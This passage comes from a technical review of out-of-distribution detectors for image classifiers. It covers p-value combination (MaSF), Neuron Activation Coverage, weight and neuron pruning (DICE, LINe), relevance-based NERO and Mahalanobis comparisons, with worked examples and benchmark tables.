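XOOD-M worked very well when images looked different from the training set and badly when they looked similar. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 99.3% for house numbers but only 70.7% for CIFAR-100, where maximum softmax probability reached 89.3%. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one, its AUROC fell to 43.1%, worse than guessing. Berglind and colleagues argue that this isn't necessarily bad, because the two datasets contain related classes such as trucks and pickup trucks. But the task was to detect classes absent from training, and a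 layer's extreme activations carried little information about whether a class was new.

### Combining p-values

A p-value measures how unusual an activation is without a sharp cutoff. In *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*, Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) calculate one for every channel by comparing the maximum of the channel's map with the maxima on training images of the predicted class. If 9 of 1,000 training images give a value at least as high, the chance of such a high value is about (9 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or 1%. Doubling this to allow for unusually low values as well gives a p-value of 2%.

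The p-values put all channels on the same scale, whatever their typical activation. There are two standard ways to combine them. The Simes test sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest and takes the smallest value of

`m · p_(i) / i`

where p_(i) is the i-th lowest. The Fisher test adds up their logarithms:

`−2 · Σ_i log(p_i)`

With four independent channels, the two tests respond to different patterns:

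| p-values of the four channels | Combined p-value, Simes | Combined p-value, Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Simes is more sensitive to one very unusual channel, and Fisher to many slightly unusual ones. Haroush and colleagues tried both tests for combining the channels within a layer and for combining the layers. They used ResNets and DenseNets trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or house numbers, and measured the share of novel images caught while rejecting 5% of familiar ones:

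| Test across channels | Test across layers | Maximum of each map | Mean of each map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simes | Fisher | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Fisher | Fisher | 95.3% | 89.8% |
| Simes | Simes | 95.3% | 87.9% |
| Fisher | Simes | 90.1% | 80.1% |

The best combination, called MaSF, slightly beat the strongest earlier method in the comparison, at 94.9%. That earlier method compares products of channel activations with their normal ranges. Mahalanobis distance caught 86.1% and maximum softmax probability 46.7%.

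Most of MaSF's success depends on using many layers. When it used only the features that enter the last pooling step, it detected 64.7% of novel images. The novel datasets differed from the familiar ones in more than their classes, and early layers can detect these differences. In a separate test, giving more weight to the final layer improved detection of novel inputs that were closer to the training data.

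When Haroush and colleagues kept a random 10% of the channels, MaSF still caught 95.2% of novel images, and with 5% it caught 94.5%. If only a few channels in each layer reacted to a novel image, that could explain the advantage of Simes across channels, but a random selection would usually miss most of those channels. Strong correlation between channels would explain both results, because many channels would carry the same signal and Fisher would count it repeatedly.

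Haroush and colleagues' framework also guarantees a limit on false alarms. The researcher calibrates the final score on familiar images that the network did not train on, and rejects an image only if its p-value is at most 5% for every class. On average, the detector then rejects no more than 5% of familiar images. The guarantee doesn't cover how many novel images the detector will catch. MaSF tests only the predicted class, which weakens the guarantee when the network mislabels a familiar image. The main benchmark also used training images for calibration, though results with held-out images were similar.

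P-values still lose some information about the activations. Once an activation exceeds every recorded value, increasing it further doesn't change its p-value. A two-tailed p-value can also miss a gap in the middle of the distribution, which a density estimate would reveal. If a neuron's activations on familiar images are all close to either 0 or 4, an activation of 2 lies between the extremes and can get a high p-value, even if no familiar image has ever produced it.

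### Coverage in software testing

*Neuron Activation Coverage*, or NAC, estimates such a density for each neuron. Its name comes from software testing, where statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. Tests cannot expose a bug in a statement they never execute. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced an equivalent for neural networks called neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input.

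Later measures are more detailed. One, described in *TensorFuzz* (2018), divides the range of a neuron's training activations into k sections and counts how many the test inputs reach. Others count the neurons whose activations fall outside their training range on test inputs, or the neurons that are ever among the most active in their layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares several of these measures and provides a tool for calculating them.

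Critics doubt that high coverage means a network has few undetected errors. A neuron counts as covered once any input activates it, even if the network mislabels that input. Coverage also depends heavily on the network and the data. In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 test images of handwritten digits together covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, while a set of malware files covered 100% in other networks. *NCCR* (2025) points out that different classes naturally activate different shares of the neurons, and concludes that blindly trying to raise coverage is unreasonable. Errors can also occur in states that the training data covers well, as with the misclassified locomotive painting in the Deephys study.

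NAC instead uses coverage to find unusual inputs. It measures how often training images have put each neuron in its current state, and treats an image as novel if many neurons are in rare states. The objection about undetected errors matters less here, because NAC is meant to find unusual inputs even if they don't expose a bug.

The objection matters more for NAC's other use, choosing between versions of a model saved during training. Yibing Liu and colleagues, who developed NAC, expected versions with broader coverage to perform better on new kinds of images. On four groups of datasets, the average rank correlation between coverage and accuracy on such images ranged from 0.41 to 0.66 across four networks, compared with 0.30 to 0.62 for accuracy on familiar images. Choosing by coverage rather than by accuracy on familiar images raised the selected models' accuracy by only 0.17 to 1.07 points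 on average, so coverage was a slightly better guide but far from reliable.

### How NAC scores a neuron

NAC does not build its histogram from activations alone. It first multiplies each activation by a gradient, which measures how a small increase in that activation would change the network's confidence. Confidence here means the KL divergence between equal probabilities for all C classes and the network's softmax probabilities p:

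`D = Σ_k (1/C) · log((1/C) / p_k)`

D is zero when every class is equally likely and grows as the probabilities become more uneven. For a penultimate neuron j, the gradient is

`∂D/∂z_j = Σ_k w_jk · (p_k − 1/C)`

The neuron's state is then

`σ(α · z_j · ∂D/∂z_j)`

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α controls how steeply it does so. A state above 0.5 means that the neuron's activity supports the network's confident prediction, and a state below 0.5 means that it works against it.

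To build the profile, the detector calculates the neuron's state for a sample of training images and sorts the states into bins. The density in a bin is the number of images in it, divided by the total number of images and by the width of the bin. Coverage is

`min(density, r) / r`

so any density of at least r counts as fully familiar. Without this cap, a few very common states would dominate the score.

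As an example, take a neuron in a classifier with four classes. Its weight is 0.6 to "beagle" and −0.2 to each of the others. With 100 training images, five bins and r = 1, its histogram might look like this:

| State | Training images | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 70 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 22 | 1.1 | 1 |

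Suppose a new image gives the neuron an activation of 2, and α = 2. If the network assigns a probability of 97% to "beagle" and 1% to each other class, the gradient is 0.576 and the state is σ(2 · 2 · 0.576) = 0.91, which has a coverage of 1. If it assigns 40% to "beagle" and 20% to each other class, the state is 0.62 and the coverage drops to 0.3. If it assigns 97% to another class, the state is 0.32 and the coverage is 0.1.

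The activation is 2 in all three cases, so a histogram of raw activations couldn't distinguish them. NAC can, because its state also contains the class probabilities, which depend on the whole network. Low coverage can mean that the neuron's activation is unusual, or that the activation is normal but doesn't fit the network's prediction.

The formula also gives a neuron with zero activation a state of 0.5, whatever the image shows. In the example, the neuron is inactive or nearly so on most training images, so that state has full coverage. If a novel animal lacks the feature this neuron responds to, the neuron's inactivity won't lower the image's score. NAC uses one profile for all classes, so it cannot detect that the neuron should have been active for the predicted class.

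The detector averages coverage over all the neurons in a layer and adds up the averages from several layers. A low total indicates a novel input. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, one neuron in a state never seen before lowers the average by at most 1/2,048, whereas a box would reject the image because of that one neuron.

Yibing Liu and colleagues also measured how much each part of the state contributes. They used the last convolutional stage of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

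| Information in the state | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation only | 89.42% | 45.70% |
| Confidence only (p − 1/C) | 80.96% | 59.39% |
| Activation and confidence | 89.47% | 44.71% |
| Activation, confidence and effect on the logits | 94.57% | 26.89% |

Raw activations alone separate familiar from novel images fairly well. Adding both the neuron's effect on the logits and the network's confidence raises AUROC by about five points, so NAC's full result reflects more than the information in single activations.

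### NAC's results

The main tests follow the OpenOOD benchmark. On CIFAR-10, NAC averaged 94.60% AUROC over four far-novelty datasets. The best earlier result was 93.48%, from ViM, and nearest neighbours scored 92.96%. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far z lies outside the main directions of familiar features.

On CIFAR-100, NAC's average AUROC was 86.98%. *Neuron Activation Coverage* highlights ViM, at 81.70%, as the closest competitor because ViM had the lowest average FPR95 of the earlier methods. But RMDS, a version of Mahalanobis distance that subtracts the distance to the average of all familiar images, had the highest AUROC of those methods, at 82.92%. NAC led RMDS by 4.1 points and ViM by 5.3.

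| Novel dataset | CIFAR-10, NAC | CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours | CIFAR-100, NAC | CIFAR-100, RMDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.86% | 94.26% | 93.15% | 79.74% |
| House numbers | 96.05% | 92.67% | 92.40% | 84.89% |
| Textures | 95.64% | 93.16% | 89.32% | 83.65% |
| Places365 | 91.85% | 91.77% | 73.05% | 83.40% |

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, NAC did much worse than RMDS on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. Yibing Liu and colleagues suggest that the network's neurons are less stable because it classifies only 77.25% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 95.06% for the CIFAR-10 network. But low accuracy is at most part of the explanation, since NAC worked well on the other three datasets with the same network, and RMDS performed adequately on Places365.

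The kind of novelty may matter more. Unlike the other three datasets, Places365 contains ordinary photographs, so NAC may mainly be detecting differences in appearance. Its lead almost disappears on near novelty, which fits this explanation. For the CIFAR-10 network, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 images was 89.78%, compared with 89.73% for nearest neighbours.

On ImageNet, NAC came first when Yibing Liu and colleagues averaged the results of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Its strength is that it works on both kinds of network, though it isn't clearly the best on either. On the ResNet-50, its average over three novel datasets was 95.29%, slightly below the 95.74% of ASH, which removes weak activations and adjusts the rest. On the vision transformer, NAC reached 93.16%, while ASH fell to about chance.

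### How the researchers chose NAC's settings

Each layer has its own number of bins, steepness α and minimum number of images for full coverage, so four layers have 12 settings. Yibing Liu and colleagues chose them using both familiar and novel validation images, as the benchmark allows. For the CIFAR networks, the novel images came from Tiny ImageNet, which is not one of the four far-novelty datasets.

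For ImageNet, the images used to choose NAC's settings came from OpenImage-O, a varied set of photographs. The remaining OpenImage-O images formed one of the three test datasets, so NAC's result on that dataset doesn't show how well the settings work on an unfamiliar source of images. The same problem affects NAC's near-novelty result on Tiny ImageNet.

The steepness α can make a large difference. With only the last stage of the CIFAR-10 network, AUROC was 93.21% at α = 100, 86.00% at α = 500 and 54.69% at α = 1,000. Someone with no novel images for validation could easily choose a poor value. The profile needs little data. For the ResNets, 1,000 training images were enough, about 0.1% of ImageNet.

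The choice of layers is less clear-cut. The published comparison gives these average AUROCs:

| Stages of the network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last stage only | 93.21% | 58.37% | 94.57% |
| Last two | 94.35% | 85.25% | 95.05% |
| Last three | 94.46% | 86.94% | 95.23% |
| All four | 94.60% | 86.98% | 95.29% |

The figures for all four stages match the main test results, so this comparison used the test datasets and is not independent evidence for using every stage. The bias is probably small, because the earliest stage adds at most 0.14 points.

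On CIFAR-100, the last stage alone was only slightly better than guessing, and adding the stage before it raised AUROC by almost 27 points. Earlier stages respond to simpler visual patterns, which again suggests that much of NAC's success on CIFAR-100 comes from how the novel images look.

### Later work on NAC

*Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (Franke, Förster and colleagues, 2026) adapts NAC to networks that predict a number instead of a class. These networks have no softmax probabilities, so the paper replaces the confidence measure with the Mahalanobis distance between a prediction and the average prediction on familiar data. It tests the adapted method on ten small tabular datasets, using a network with 128 neurons in each hidden layer.

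Franke and colleagues created novel inputs by adding noise with an average size of four standard deviations to every measurement. They calculated how strongly each detector's score correlated with whether an input was novel. NAC had the highest correlation on six of the ten datasets, ahead of a group of ten networks and a method that randomly switches off neurons during prediction. But the test was easy for NAC, because the shift was large and they chose NAC's settings using novel inputs made in the same way.

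They also checked whether the scores could predict errors on familiar inputs. NAC had the lowest correlation with the size of the error on seven of the ten datasets. This is useful in a novelty detector, which should not flag an input that is familiar but difficult. However, it also makes a normal NAC score weak evidence that a prediction is correct.

The pytorch-ood library of OOD detectors includes an implementation of the original version. According to *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.nac*, which is labeled "AI Coded", the default is 50 bins that are narrow near 0 and 1 and wide near 0.5. One bin covers all states from about 0.30 to 0.50, so a neuron that mildly opposes the prediction can look the same as one that barely affects it. The code comes without benchmark results, and Franke and colleagues did not test image classifiers, so neither replicates NAC's results on CIFAR or ImageNet.

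## Weighting neurons by their effect on the prediction

An unusual activation matters little to a prediction if the neuron has almost no weight to the predicted class. Neuron Activation Coverage performed considerably better on ImageNet once it accounted for each neuron's effect on the logits. Other detectors use this effect to decide which neurons or weights to keep. Removing the rest often improves detection, but it can also discard a neuron's response to something new.

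### One logit and five neurons

The simplest measure of a neuron's effect is its contribution to a logit, which is its activation times its weight. *ITP* (2024), which prunes a classifier's weights to improve detection, defines a weight's contribution as the change in a class score when the weight is set to zero. In the last layer, the two definitions give the same number.

Suppose a network labels a novel animal as a beagle, and the beagle logit depends on five neurons with no added constant:

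| Neuron | Activation | Average on beagles | Weight to "beagle" | Contribution | Change in logit from the beagle average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.12 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −1.20 | −1.08 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.60 |

The animal's logit is 1.42, compared with an average of 4.00 for beagles. Neuron 3 has by far the most unusual activation but changes the logit by only 0.10.

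The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's gain among its members. For neurons, the calculation adds them to the network one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages each neuron's changes over every possible order, of which there are 120 for five neurons. The order doesn't affect how much a neuron changes a logit, so its Shapley value equals its contribution if absent neurons have an activation of zero. The last column shows the Shapley values when absent neurons instead have their average activations on beagles.

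Shapley values are more useful when the output isn't a simple sum. Suppose an output cannot exceed 2, and either of two neurons can raise it from 0 to 2 alone. Removing just one neuron leaves the output at 2, so scoring neurons by the effect of removing them gives both a 0. The Shapley value instead averages what a neuron adds over both orders in which the two can be added. The first neuron adds 2 and the second adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1.

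Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for large networks because the number of possible groups doubles with every added neuron. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) estimates them from random orderings of the neurons and concentrates on the neurons whose values are still uncertain. On one image classifier, this method needed fewer than 10,000 samples for most filters, compared with about 100,000 for plain sampling. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses a similar estimate for networks that learn several tasks in sequence.

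Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with an output value and divides it among the neurons in proportion to their contributions. If it starts with the beagle logit, neuron 1 receives `(2.00 / 1.42) · 1.42 = 2.00`, the same as its contribution. If it starts with a beagle probability of 71%, every value is half as large. *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* (2019) shows that LRP can also approximate Shapley values in deeper networks if it starts with the Shapley values of the output.

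Ranked by size regardless of sign, the five neurons come out as follows:

| Measure | Order, highest first |
|---|---|
| Distance from the average activation on beagles | 3, 4, 5, 2, 1 |
| Contribution | 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 |
| Shapley value, with zero for absent neurons | 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 |
| Relevance, starting with the beagle logit | 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 |
| Shapley value, with the beagle average for absent neurons | 4, 2, 5, 3, 1 |

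Neuron 5 is inactive on this image, so it contributes nothing to the logit, even though its inactivity lowers the logit by 0.60. A detector that ranked neurons by their contributions on the new image would therefore ignore a missing familiar feature. DICE and LINe avoid this problem by using familiar images to compute the ranking.

### DICE

Directed Sparsification, or DICE, keeps only the last-layer weights with the highest average contributions. To rank them, Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, calculate

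`w_jk · (average of z_j over all familiar images)`

for every neuron j and class k. On ImageNet, they keep the top 30% of the 2,048,000 weights, set the rest to zero and calculate the energy score from the new logits. A neuron can therefore keep its weight to one class and lose its weight to another. The classifier still uses the original weights to choose a label. Sun and Li selected the percentage from six candidates, using random noise as the novel images.

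On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, DICE cut average FPR95 over four novel datasets from 58.41% to 34.75%. ReAct's activation clipping did slightly better, at 31.43%, and combining the two methods lowered it to 27.25%. DICE did better than ReAct on Textures (31.72% compared with 47.30%) but worse on the other three datasets.

Sun and Li also removed 70% of the weights or neurons in other ways:

| What remains | FPR95 on ImageNet |
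|---|---|
| All weights | 58.41% |
| Weights with the highest average contributions (DICE) | 34.75% |
| Largest weights, positive or negative | 52.81% |
| Randomly chosen weights | 76.28% |
| Randomly chosen neurons | 83.91% |
| Neurons with the largest weight vectors | 90.80% |

The choice of weights matters, and most of the gain comes from removing a small group of them. When Sun and Li removed only the 10% of weights with the lowest average contributions, FPR95 fell to 40.25%, about three-quarters of DICE's full improvement. Activations in this network cannot be negative, so the lowest average contributions come from negative weights. Removing 30% of the weights gave an FPR95 of 34.70%, and removing 70% gave 34.75%. The weights between those two cutoffs have contributions close to zero, which would explain why removing them hardly affects detection.

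DICE's ranking may also depend less on activations than its formula suggests. The ReAct study found that neurons in an ImageNet ResNet-50 have nearly equal average activations on familiar images. If the averages were exactly equal, ranking by contribution would be the same as ranking by weight, from most positive to most negative. The only difference between DICE and a method that keeps the largest weights of either sign would then be that DICE removes the large negative ones. Sun and Li attribute DICE's advantage over that method to removing negative weights, which they say add noise.

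Sun and Li's theoretical explanation is that novel images activate neurons that are normally unimportant for a class, which makes the class's logit more variable. If the neurons' contributions to the logit are independent, removing some of them reduces its variance by the sum of the removed contributions' variances. The variance also falls on familiar images, but Sun and Li argue that those images keep most of their useful signal.

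Removing negative weights could also make detection worse. In the five-neuron example, keeping only neurons 1, 2 and 5 raises the novel animal's logit from 1.42 to 2.50 and the average beagle's from 4.00 to 4.10. The gap shrinks from 2.58 to 1.60 because neuron 4, now removed, was responding to something unlike a beagle. Sun and Li found that removing negative weights helped on a network trained on CIFAR-100. Removing the lowest 10% of contributions widened the average gap between the highest logits of familiar and novel images from 6.67 to 7.36.

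### Novel classes from the same dataset

Sun and Li's novel images came from different datasets, so they could differ from the training images in more than their classes. Dietterich and Guyer instead tested DICE on classes held out from the same dataset, or on other ImageNet classes, and found little or no gain over max logit:

| Source of classes | AUROC, max logit | AUROC, DICE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 86.8% |
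| CIFAR-100 | 75.7% | 73.8% |
| ImageNette, ten ImageNet classes | 81.4% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet, easier novel classes | 81.8% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet, harder novel classes | 73.2% | 73.3% |

The comparison isn't a perfect test of pruning, because DICE uses the energy score instead of max logit. Dietterich and Guyer also describe DICE as removing 90% of the weights, while Sun and Li removed 70% on ImageNet. The higher pruning rate is unlikely to explain the result by itself, because removing 90% still lowered FPR95 from 58.41% to 40.10% in Sun and Li's ImageNet test. More probably, much of DICE's benefit depends on novel images that look different from the training images or show different kinds of scene.

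The contributions still help distinguish novel images from familiar ones when the classes come from one dataset. Dietterich and Guyer compared familiar and novel CIFAR-100 images that the network had assigned to the same class. The novel images produced smaller contributions, as the Familiarity Hypothesis predicts. Max logit already sums these contributions, so pruning may have had little left to improve.

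### LINe

Leveraging Important Neurons, or LINe (Ahn, Park and Kim, 2023), combines pruning with clipping and chooses different neurons for each predicted class. A count of active neurons in an ImageNet ResNet-50 partly motivated the method. Most neurons in the penultimate layer had activations above zero on ImageNet images, but fewer did on Textures and iNaturalist.

The method first calculates each neuron's importance to a class on training images of that class:

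`average of |activation · gradient of the class output|`

Ahn and colleagues call this an approximation of the Shapley value. Strictly, it approximates the effect of removing one neuron, which can differ from the Shapley value, as the example with two interchangeable neurons shows. For a logit in the last layer, the gradient is the weight, so the formula gives the exact size of the contribution. LINe's ranking therefore differs from DICE's only because it ignores the sign and uses a separate average for each class.

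For a new image, LINe sets the activations of the neurons least important to the predicted class to zero. It then multiplies each neuron's importance by its weights to all the classes and removes the weights with the lowest products. Finally, it caps the remaining activations at 0.8 on ImageNet and calculates the energy score. If every active neuron reached this cap, each logit would amount to a weighted count of active neurons, because it would equal 0.8 times the sum of their remaining weights, plus a constant.

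Ahn and colleagues used the same novel datasets as Sun and Li, with a DenseNet for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The average FPR95 was:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 48.73% | 80.13% | 66.95% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31.42% | 55.37% | 87.43% |
| Energy | 26.55% | 68.45% | 58.41% |
| Energy with ReAct | 26.45% | 62.27% | 31.43% |
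| DICE | 20.83% | 49.72% | 34.75% |
| DICE with ReAct | 16.48% | 49.57% | 27.25% |
| LINe | 14.71% | 35.67% | 20.70% |

They also tested the parts of LINe separately on ImageNet:

| Clipping | Neuron pruning | Weight pruning | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 58.41% |
| yes | no | no | 35.40% |
| no | yes | yes | 44.88% |
| yes | yes | no | 26.88% |
| yes | no | yes | 23.19% |
| yes | yes | yes | 20.70% |

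The Shapley value can also divide LINe's improvement between clipping and pruning. Clipping lowers FPR95 by 23.0 points if it comes before both kinds of pruning and by 24.2 if it comes after, so its share is the average, 23.6 points. Pruning accounts for the other 14.1 points, only part of which comes from neuron pruning. With clipping in place, neuron pruning lowers FPR95 by 8.5 points without weight pruning, but by only 2.5 with it.

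These figures may overstate the benefit of pruning, because 0.8 is a poor limit for clipping alone. At ReAct's limit of 1.0, clipping alone reached 31.43% and LINe reached 21.69%, so pruning lowered the figure by 9.7 points.

The result also depends heavily on how much LINe removes. Its best ImageNet setting, which reaches an FPR95 of 20.70%, discards the least important 10% of neurons and 10% of weights, so about 1,843 of the 2,048 neurons remain for each class. FPR95 rises to 25.41% if LINe discards 30% of the neurons instead, and to 28.43% if it discards 30% of the weights. Ahn and colleagues compared 25 combinations on the test datasets, and the second best reached 24.36%. Because they used the test datasets for this comparison, the 20.70% may be too optimistic for new ones.

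On CIFAR-10, the best setting discarded 90% of both neurons and weights. Ahn and colleagues suggest that this network has more neurons than necessary, so many of them respond to several classes. About 23% of its neurons ranked in the top 10% by importance for more than 30% of the classes, compared with 0.15% in the ImageNet network. But more than 30% of the classes means only four classes on CIFAR-10 and more than 300 on ImageNet, so the difference doesn't by itself show that the CIFAR-10 network is too large.

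### NERO

Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues (2025), in *NERO*, use relevance to detect abnormalities in images of the digestive tract. NERO keeps all the neurons and checks whether their relevance follows a pattern typical of a known class. For each penultimate neuron j, the relevance is

`r_j = Σ_k (w_jk · z_j / total input to class k) · ŷ_k`

where ŷ_k is the network's prediction for class k. The total input includes the class's constant b_k, which receives its own share of relevance.

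If ŷ_k in this formula is the logit, it equals the total input and the two cancel out. Each neuron's relevance is then its activation times the sum of its weights to all classes, and the relevance of the constants is the same for every image. Chhetri and colleagues found that the constants' relevance helped distinguish novel images, so their calculation presumably uses something else, such as probabilities or the predicted class's logit alone. If it uses probabilities, a logit close to zero could produce very large relevance values even when the activations are ordinary.

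NERO next uses principal component analysis to reduce the neurons' relevance values to their main directions of variation. It averages the results for each familiar class and measures the distance from a new image to the nearest average. It adds the size of the constants' relevance, scaled so that both parts have equal averages on training images. Finally, it multiplies the sum by the total normalized activity of the k least relevant neurons to produce a score, and a higher score indicates novelty.

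The tests used two collections of endoscopy images. In Kvasir-v2, the three classes showing healthy parts of the digestive tract were familiar, and the other five classes were novel. In GastroVision, 11 classes of normal and anatomical findings were familiar, and images of disease and treatment were novel. Each test took its familiar and novel images from the same collection, so the tests are closer to Dietterich and Guyer's comparison than to Sun and Li's.

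Chhetri and colleagues compared their detector with ten others on a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer called DeiT. The table also shows the best competing result for each measure. NECO is a detector based on the geometry of class features.

| Dataset and network | NERO, AUROC | Best other AUROC | NERO, FPR95 | Best other FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kvasir-v2, ResNet-18 | 90.76% | 91.77%, ODIN | 28.84% | 35.44%, ODIN |
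| Kvasir-v2, DeiT | 92.73% | 94.50%, Mahalanobis | 18.96% | 21.86%, Mahalanobis |
| GastroVision, ResNet-18 | 75.95% | 79.81%, NECO | 74.33% | 71.61%, NECO |
| GastroVision, DeiT | 82.03% | 76.95%, NECO | 76.74% | 78.37%, ViM |

NERO had the lowest FPR95 in three of the four tests but the highest AUROC in only one. On GastroVision, it still accepted about three-quarters of the novel images at the 95% threshold. Clipping high activations lowered the energy score's AUROC in all four tests.

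The published results don't show how much of NERO's performance comes from relevance. A reviewer asked for a test without the constants' relevance. Chhetri and colleagues replied that including it consistently improved performance, especially FPR95, but the final version of *NERO* gives no figures for this. The paper also doesn't test the distance part alone or compare it with the same calculation on ordinary activations. In the same reply, they said that values of k between 40% and 60% of the neurons worked well and that they reported the best one, which probably makes the results slightly optimistic.

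They also mapped which parts of the image made the four most relevant neurons for a familiar class relevant. On images of the pylorus, the opening between the stomach and the intestine, the maps were strong and concentrated. On images of polyps, they were weaker and more diffuse. This could be because the polyp images lack familiar features, but neurons chosen for one class would probably also be less relevant on images of another familiar class. Repeating the comparison with images of a different healthy landmark would show whether the pattern is specific to unfamiliar classes.

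### Choosing neurons for each image

Other methods choose what to prune differently. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, average gradients over the training images to measure how sensitive the network is to each weight and neuron, then remove those they judge to cause overfitting. *ITP* adapts its pruning to each image, guided by the distribution of each weight's contributions. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same definition of contribution and also concentrates on the last layer. It argues that this layer captures the high-level content most relevant to novelty, and that contributions there take little computation to calculate.

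A detector can also prune activations without considering their weights, by keeping only the strongest in each image. Guglielmo and Masana compared this with scaling, which multiplies an image's activations by a factor based on how much of their total comes from the strongest. In three of the four main OpenOOD set-ups, pruning separated familiar and novel images better over a broad range of cutoffs. But the advantage depended strongly on the cutoff, so a method that works well at one cutoff may fail at another.

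### Neurons that the known classes do not use

Weighting neurons by their effect on known classes can hide a response to something new, as in the attenuation hypothesis. If a neuron responds to wings but has zero weight to every known class, DICE and LINe would miss its response to a bird, and its relevance score would be zero.

NERO's last step could detect it, because a strong response in a neuron with little relevance increases the novelty score. LINe does the opposite and sets such neurons to zero. But without a test of that step alone, NERO's results don't show whether these neurons help.

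Sun and Li tested a related group by keeping only the weights with the lowest average contributions. FPR95 was 91.87% on CIFAR-10 and 99.70% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95% for random guessing. However, the lowest contributions come from strongly negative weights, and the wing neuron's weights are zero. Neurons like it contribute zero on every image, so testing them would require a score based on their activations.

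## Judging neuron-level scores against whole-network detectors

A neuron-level score treats each neuron's activation separately, while Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour methods compare the layer's whole activation vector with those of familiar images. Both approaches miss some out-of-distribution images, and which one works better depends on how a novel image changes the layer's activations.

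### Two worked examples

Suppose two neurons each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on familiar images, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A new image gives activations of +1.5 and −1.5. Each neuron is at least that far from its mean on about 13% of familiar images, so a check of their separate ranges finds nothing unusual. The combination is extremely rare, however. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is

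`(1.5² + 1.5² + 2 · 0.9 · 1.5 · 1.5) / (1 − 0.9²) = 45`

which makes the distance about 6.7. If both neurons were at +1.5, it would be only 1.5.

Suppose a layer has 2,048 independent neurons and an image puts one of them six standard deviations from its mean. On familiar images, the squared distance averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 64. The unusual neuron adds only 36, little more than half a standard deviation, so the distance hardly changes. Rejecting any image whose largest single deviation exceeds 4.2 standard deviations would catch this one, while rejecting only 5% of familiar images.

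The next table applies both detectors to a layer of 2,048 neurons, with normally distributed activations and a false alarm rate of 5%:

| Change in the layer | Caught by the largest deviation | Caught by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron is six standard deviations out | 100% | 13% |
| Every neuron shifts by 0.3 standard deviations | 9% | 87% |
| Two correlated neurons are at +1.5 and −1.5 | 5% | 16% |

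Mahalanobis distance easily detects a break in the pair's usual correlation when the layer has only those two neurons, but in a layer of 2,048 the signal is mostly lost. A novel image has to break many of the usual relationships between neurons to stand out.

How a detector combines neurons can matter as much as whether it scores them separately. Neuron Activation Coverage averages over the layer rather than taking the largest deviation, so a single unusual neuron would barely change its score.

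### Conditions for a fair comparison

Detectors should be compared on the same trained network and the same novel images, because their ranking can otherwise reverse. *AdaSCALE* tested ASH, which removes weak activations and enlarges the rest, on a Wide-ResNet and a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. Average FPR95 on far novelty was 39.58% for the energy score and 63.12% for ASH. Hassan and colleagues used the same two types of network, and their figures average 22.5% for energy and 17.5% for ASH. The novel datasets only partly overlap, the networks were trained separately, and ASH has several versions, any of which could explain the disagreement.

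The comparison also needs both near and far out-of-distribution datasets, and the average for either group can hide large differences between its datasets. ImageNet-O, one of the usual near datasets for ImageNet, consists of images to which a ResNet-50 gave confident labels. On that network, maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 28.62% on ImageNet-O, compared with 79.94% on NINCO, another near dataset. A detector can therefore raise its near average for ResNet-50 a lot just by relying less on confidence.

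The baselines have to work properly too. In Hassan and colleagues' ResNet-50 tests, nearest neighbours averaged 85.8% AUROC across iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. *OpenOOD v1.5* reports 90.2% for those datasets, though it leaves out a few categories of Textures. The original method scales every feature vector to length one, while Hassan and colleagues describe a version that compares the raw vectors, which may explain some of the gap.

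*Catalyst*, a paper by the same four researchers, reports an FPR95 of 79.08% and an AUROC of 94.43% for nearest neighbours on SUN. Their DAVIS study reports almost the same FPR95, 78.95%, but an AUROC of 77.44%. An FPR95 of 79% limits the AUROC to about 96%, and a detector would need an almost perfect ranking elsewhere to approach that limit, so the 94.43% figure probably comes from a different calculation.

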